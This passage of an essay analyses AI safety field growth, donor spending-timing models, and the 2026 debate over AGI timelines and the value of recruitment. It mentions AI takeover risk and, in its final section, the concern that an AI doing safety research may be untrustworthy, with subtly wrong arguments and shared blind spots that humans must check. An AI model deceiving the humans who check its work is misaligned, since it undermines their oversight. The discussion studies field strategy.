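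The fellows' later careers are hard to interpret. Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and continued to work on making machine learning reliable. When Aidan Gomez won his award in 2019, his research included scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. He co-founded Cohere, which builds large language models. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before they answer. Someone who thinks faster progress in AI is dangerous might count Gomez's and Brown's careers against the programme, but both were already very capable AI researchers and might well have done the same without the money.

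Open Philanthropy could help settle this by comparing its fellows with the applicants it nearly chose. If the two groups were doing similar amounts of safety research ten years later, the awards probably changed little. Open Philanthropy turned down more than 170 applicants in 2018 and more than 165 in 2019, but the first camp turned away only seven people, too few for the same test. This comparison could still miss some effects, since a well-funded fellowship might also encourage unsuccessful applicants to take AI safety seriously.

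More than one programme can also count the same person as a recruit. The camp's organisers list four former participants who became scholars at FHI, two who became interns there and two who became interns at CHAI. If each programme counts them, the combined total will exceed the number of researchers the field gained. A funder deciding whether to pay for another camp needs to know how many of these participants would have reached FHI or CHAI without attending.

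## Field growth and the timing argument since 2020

Several programmes can claim the same recruit, so counting jobs is a better way to measure AI safety's growth than adding up recruits. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese listed every organisation he could find and guessed how many people worked on safety at each, using staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

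A rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, made up of 26% in technical work and 71% in the rest. Some of this is only a better search, because McAleese included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022. He also fitted curves to the whole period from 2010 to 2025, which gave 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. (A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, so the 30% can only be an average.)

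The fitted rates depend on the field's headcount in earlier years, which McAleese did not have. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its present size. The table applies both assumptions to his 2025 list of technical organisations.

| Year | Always at 2025 size | Steady growth from one person | Other estimates |
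|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 |
| 2018 | 134 | 53 | |
| 2019 | 134 | 65 | |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | About 50 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 | Under 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 100 to 150 |
| 2023 | 522 | 245 | |
| 2024 | 580 | 375 | |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

The other estimates are much closer to the steady-growth column. They come from several people, including Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who gave the figure for 2017 and the lower one for 2022. A reader who remembered 2015 also thought McAleese's figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year DeepMind started.

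Whether growth appears to have sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 depends on how we assume each organisation grew. If organisations were always at their 2025 size, the technical field grew by 42% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by only 16% a year after that. If they grew steadily from one person, the field grew by 34% a year and then by 56%. The assumptions largely determine these results, since the first puts all of an organisation's hiring in its founding year and the second spreads it out until 2025. The truth is probably somewhere between the two.

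The 2025 total is uncertain too, and comments below the forum copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* challenged it in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical FTEs there, where McAleese had listed 10. He also pointed out that the list omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, as well as many Chinese groups. But someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from transformative AI. Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years upwards, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. Part of the upward revision came from the change of rule, however, which weakens that inference.

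### Recruitment or visible progress?

A rough way to separate the effects of earlier field-building from those of AI progress is to ask what would have happened if the growth of the late 2010s had simply continued. From 2017 to 2020 the technical field grew by 12% a year on the first rule and 23% on the second. At those rates it would have had between 225 and 270 people in 2025, about two fifths of the actual total. Something else has to explain the other three fifths. (The unexplained part may be larger still. Groups that closed early, such as RAISE, are missing from the list, so the field of 2017 was larger than it appears and grew more slowly up to 2020.)

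Visible AI progress is the most obvious explanation for the growth, though the dates do not fit ChatGPT's release especially well. Three of the technical organisations were founded in 2020, nine in 2021 and 14 in 2022. Of the 604 technical FTEs in 2025, 114 worked at organisations founded before 2020, 247 at those founded from 2020 to 2022 and 243 at newer ones. About three fifths therefore worked at organisations that existed by the end of 2022, although many may have joined later. Earlier progress in language models may have persuaded some of the founders, and delayed returns from the programmes of 2016 to 2019 could also have contributed.

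The fortunes that donors had committed to effective altruism also grew, from roughly $10 billion in 2015 to $32 billion in 2022, and AI safety received a share of the spending. Those fortunes came largely from technology and cryptocurrency, so their size depended little on recruitment or AI progress.

Government bodies are the clearest case of growth from outside the field. McAleese lists 75 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together about an eighth of the whole field. Governments created all three in 2023 or 2024, and probably would not have moved so quickly if AI had still seemed a remote technology. Although the demand for these bodies came from outside the field, people who had already studied the risks may have made them easier to staff.

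A reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that AI capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 and a doubling of yearly machine-learning papers every two years. Safety research appears to have grown at a similar rate, judging by McAleese's own recent totals. If safety has only kept its share of a fast-growing field, the AI boom could account for most of its growth. But keeping that share may have taken work, because machine-learning graduates in 2023 had many other well-paid options.

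The models of 2014 and 2015 treated the growth of the field and the date of AGI as separate inputs. Since 2020, progress in AI seems to have both brought people into the field and reduced the time they could expect to have before AGI. Ord reproduces a graph by 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, within a five-year window. The case for early recruitment is weaker when progress also draws people in, because some of the people an outreach programme hopes to find in 2026 would join by themselves in 2028. The case is stronger for training mentors and starting organisations, which newcomers will need when they arrive.

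### Two models of how fast to spend

A donor who saves money can spend more later, much as a researcher who recruits can have more colleagues later. Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of philanthropy, built a toy model to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if timelines are short. In the model, donors start with a fixed sum, decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies; otherwise, they can enjoy whatever money is left.

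The best schedule in this model depends on when AGI is expected. If the median date is about 2050, spending peaks at around 3% of capital a year. If it is a decade away, spending is 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% afterwards if AGI has not arrived. If it is a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years. The rates are low partly because donors in the model value leftover money. In an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value, Dickens found that donors should spend a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions everything they had at a certain point.

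After a reader asked about labour, which was scarcer than money at the time, Dickens reran the model with people instead of dollars. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would probably need, that capacity-building returned 20% a year and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, and then to devote about 30% of each decade's labour to research.

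This is Ord's 2014 advice taken to an extreme. At 20% a year, a field takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold. If AGI arrives much sooner, a field with 1% of the labour it needs will probably fail whatever it does, so those cases have little effect on the model's result. Even a small field has some chance of success under the logarithmic returns Cotton-Barratt assumed in 2015, and early research is worth a good deal. Dickens was not sure that he had represented labour correctly, particularly because a researcher who works today can also work next year.

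In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a much more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems that the funder's side can use. Influence means control over how people develop AGI, whether through personal connections or through policy. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the main inputs, money M, research R and influence I change as follows:

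dM/dt = r(t)M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x_R and x_I are the amounts the funder spends on research and influence each year. The rate of return r(t) starts at 20%, because the movement's wealth had been growing quickly, and falls towards 8.5%. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, since 2^0.3 is 1.23, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more new influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated, and influence loses half its value in less than three years. The factor c(t) falls over time as other people compete to influence AI developers.

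The probability Q(t) that AGI goes well, if it arrives in year t, is an S-shaped function of research and influence combined. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. If p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, the funder wants to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−0.02t) dt

where the 2% discount allows for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer solved this numerically for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. These are the approximate shares of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

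| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%, so they concluded that it should spend more in every case. The bottom row shows the effect of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder should save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is near, saving achieves nothing. The split between research and influence was roughly even throughout.

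The model does not treat field-building as a separate choice. Training a researcher adds to the research stock, winning over a developer adds to influence, and persuading people to earn money and donate counts as saving. A funder could therefore follow the schedule and still not know whether to fund a research project or a summer school. But spending 30% a year would be difficult without people to fund, so fast spending on short timelines depends on earlier field-building.

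The economist Philip Trammell thought a model of this kind was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole budget. Most donors control only part of it, and each has to consider how the others will respond. If one donor gives an extra $40 million this year and the others hold back $30 million because they think safety needs less from them, total spending rises by only $10 million. A donor who expects this may prefer to save while less patient donors spend. Working out everyone's best response turns the problem into a game, which soon becomes impossible to solve if it is as detailed as Cook and Corlouer's model. Cook replied that people who fund work on AI risk share a goal, so treating them as one actor was close enough.

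Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. One mistake made the value of waiting until AGI was visibly close depend on the units used for money. Cook accepted this but said the main results were unaffected because they assumed no spending at that stage. Another reader suspected that the model assumes an endless supply of worthwhile projects, when funders might already be paying for every project they thought did more good than harm.

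More than half of the $32 billion on which the model's budget was based belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and it disappeared when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Allocating the same 15% of the remainder to AI safety gives a budget of about $2.3 billion, down from the $4 billion Cook and Corlouer used. In their model, a poorer funder should save a larger share. Donors that year might have concluded instead that they should save less, since the crash did not wipe out what they had already spent on training researchers.

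### The dispute in 2026

Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines and leverage challenges the view that people should concentrate on short-timeline scenarios because they are neglected and dangerous. One of its arguments is that resources compound. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, eight more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by two to six.

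Its less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more in scenarios where the future is otherwise likely to go well. Even without a takeover, a small group could seize power or a pandemic could kill billions. Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the value of preventing a takeover if automation came in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave 2035 the highest value. Their estimates for that year were 29% and 54% higher than for 2027, and 93% and 58% higher than for 2045. They thought earlier automation would make a seizure of power more likely, while later automation would give authoritarian governments more influence.

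Someone who can lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers but less so for funders. These numbers are very uncertain, because many of the inputs are admitted guesses, and Forethought concedes that the people who made the estimates might have ranked 2027 first on another day. The distinction between reducing takeover risk and improving the future once that risk has passed seems more useful than the percentages. For work on improving that future, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for timelines longer than ten years.

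According to the note, outreach to school and university students is much less valuable if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of building up AI safety in China, which would take years and would matter most if China had become a leading developer by then.

Ord reached a similar conclusion in *Broad Timelines*, published on 18 March 2026, by considering uncertainty. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. He pointed out that even people known for short timelines usually have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he put a 10% chance on it taking more than about 25 years.

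Ord's best example is a book. Planning, writing and publishing one takes about five years, including the time before it has much influence. He saw about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the risk of being too late is real but lowers the expected value of a book written in 2026 by only a fifth. He thought that if someone's best option took five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. The same reasoning applies to founding organisations, completing a PhD and training promising students.

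The 80% is only part of the calculation, as Ord acknowledged. Work on AI safety may also be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, and in some cases that matters more than the chance of finishing too late. If a year of research today is worth twice as much as a year of research in 2031, a five-year project has to produce 2.5 times as much research as immediate work to match its value (2 ÷ 0.8). The deadline alone would require only 1.25 times as much (1 ÷ 0.8).

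Toby Ord's evidence that long projects can pay off well comes partly from his own career. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. He also cites AI governance, which was one academic's unfamiliar idea when he first heard of it and had hundreds of practitioners ten years later. Both are impressive successes, but movements that stay small rarely get written about, so these examples do not show what a typical attempt achieves.

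The main reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. He agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. His views had changed considerably since an older comment, in which he said they were close to a forecast for very powerful AI with a median between 2035 and 2050 and perhaps a 25% chance in the next six years or so.

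On his newer dates, Ord's book keeps about half its value instead of 80%. The difference is smaller than one might expect between two people on opposite sides of an argument about timelines. If they disagreed only about the dates, both should choose a project four times as good as the alternatives.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about leverage. Greenblatt thought work aimed at short timelines did more good because those scenarios are neglected and riskier, and because the world will have changed less, which makes it easier to know what to prepare for. He also thought people plan better when they have a concrete, near-term scenario in mind, and that most of this work will still be useful if AGI comes later than expected, whereas work meant for long timelines tends to help less if AGI comes early.

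The last of these reasons matters most for field-building. It is plausible for people, since someone who spends 2026 testing current models will still know how to do experiments in 2036. Plans that depend on who runs the leading companies or governments will probably become outdated. Ord gave several reasons to expect a very different world by 2035, including a possible invasion of Taiwan, high unemployment caused by AI, and the loss of credibility that people worried about AI might suffer if nothing dramatic has happened by then. A reader added a more serious worry about preparing for short timelines. AI companies can argue that careful people should lead the race because AGI is coming soon anyway, and then speed up the race themselves, which makes things worse if AGI would otherwise have been decades away.

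These positions are closer than the debate suggests. Greenblatt was talking about most of the field's skilled labour, and Forethought also thinks that experienced researchers working against takeover should favour short timelines. Ord addressed his conclusion to funders, career advisers and movement builders as well as to individuals, and his argument covered the whole range of work that the community supports. A researcher who could start a useful experiment tomorrow and a funder deciding whether to endow a professorship could both accept most of what all three wrote. They would still disagree about how many people should do each kind of work, and none of the three gave a number.

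### Looking back at the 2014 advice

In 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, drew readers' attention back to Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The forum's curator asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly in the decade since, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of the community.

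The replies leaned towards more growth. One person called the decade a pretty marked success but thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it cared about, and that people had several times diverted energy and resources from what made it grow. Another admired the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to leave well-paid careers for more useful ones, and thought it might have been worth investing in growth in the same way. A third said their answer mostly reflected a feeling that people with short AI timelines dominated the discussion too much. Three forum comments are weak evidence, and the people most likely to comment there are those the movement recruited.

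The growth figures allow a slightly better check of Ord's hundred hours. Technical AI safety had about a dozen salaried people in 2014 and grew roughly fiftyfold by 2025, or 43% a year. Turning one hour into a hundred over 25 to 35 years would have required only 14 to 20% a year. If all of the field's growth resulted from early recruitment, an hour spent recruiting in 2014 had become about fifty hours by 2025. If only two fifths of it did, the figure is about twenty, and lower still if some of those people would have found the field by themselves. The return on an early hour may therefore have been large, but well below a hundred hours.

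But deliberate recruitment was not the only source of the early growth. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a research paper, and it probably brought in more machine-learning researchers than most workshops did. Headcounts don't show how much of the growth came from research and how much from recruitment. A larger field was also worth having only if its members went on to do good research, which job records don't measure.

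### When AI systems do the research

In all the calculations so far, people do the research. But Forethought points out that once an AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without searching for candidates. Spending on AI workers might therefore scale up far more easily than spending on people. This favours saving money over recruiting, provided that there is a period in which AI can do safety research and humans can still control it.

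Cook and Corlouer had assumed nearly the opposite. Their model allows for a last stage when everyone can see that AGI is close. Their best guess was that doubling research spending in that stage would add less than 4% to the rate of new research, because they expected panic, secrecy and a few overworked experts inside the leading company. They noted that someone who expects to have highly capable AI assistants should use a higher figure. If AI labour is as easy to buy as Forethought suggests, the figure should be much higher, which weakens the advice to spend quickly.

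The value of recruitment depends on whether AI replaces recruits or makes them more productive. In the original break-even example, recruits start work after four years, and outreach overtakes a year of direct research after 9.5 years. Suppose AI can do ordinary research tasks from year 8.

- If AI makes the recruits unnecessary, outreach never breaks even, just as when the field ran out of jobs in year 8.
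- If each recruit can supervise AI systems and so produce ten times as much, outreach breaks even within about two months of the change.
- If only one recruit in ten can supervise and the rest have nothing to do, the date is 9.5 years, exactly as it was without AI.

The value of student outreach may therefore depend on when AI can do a junior researcher's job, which will probably be before AGI. Short timelines would then weaken the case for outreach more than an AGI forecast alone suggests, unless the students can become supervisors.

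The value of outreach also depends on how long people can go on directing AI researchers after full automation. If full automation arrives in five years, which is Greenblatt's median, outreach in 2026 will have produced only about a tenth of a researcher-year by then. With the tenfold multiplier, outreach breaks even if this period lasts about nine months. If AI improves itself so quickly that the period lasts only a few weeks, the recruits arrive too late. Forethought expects the period to be longer if AGI arrives later, because the obstacles that delay AGI would probably also slow what follows. Recruits would then have more years to train and more time to use AI labour afterwards.

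The tenfold multiplier is invented, and it applies to experienced researchers as much as to recruits. The multiplier might be much smaller for safety than for other research. A programmer can usually test code by running it, but someone who asks an AI whether a more powerful AI is safe has to judge an argument that may be wrong in ways she cannot easily test, written by a system that may not be trustworthy. Copies of the same AI may also share blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. If checking is the slow part, the number of people who can check the AI's work limits how much AI labour the field can use.

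This would make good judgement more valuable and technical execution less so, as the organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected. It would also raise the value of research that makes AI labour easier to check, which must be done before that labour is available. A field that expects to rely on AI researchers therefore has reasons both to do some direct work and to train supervisors now. People have mostly learned to judge research by spending several years doing the junior work that AI may soon take over. If organisations stop hiring for that work, they will need another way to train supervisors.
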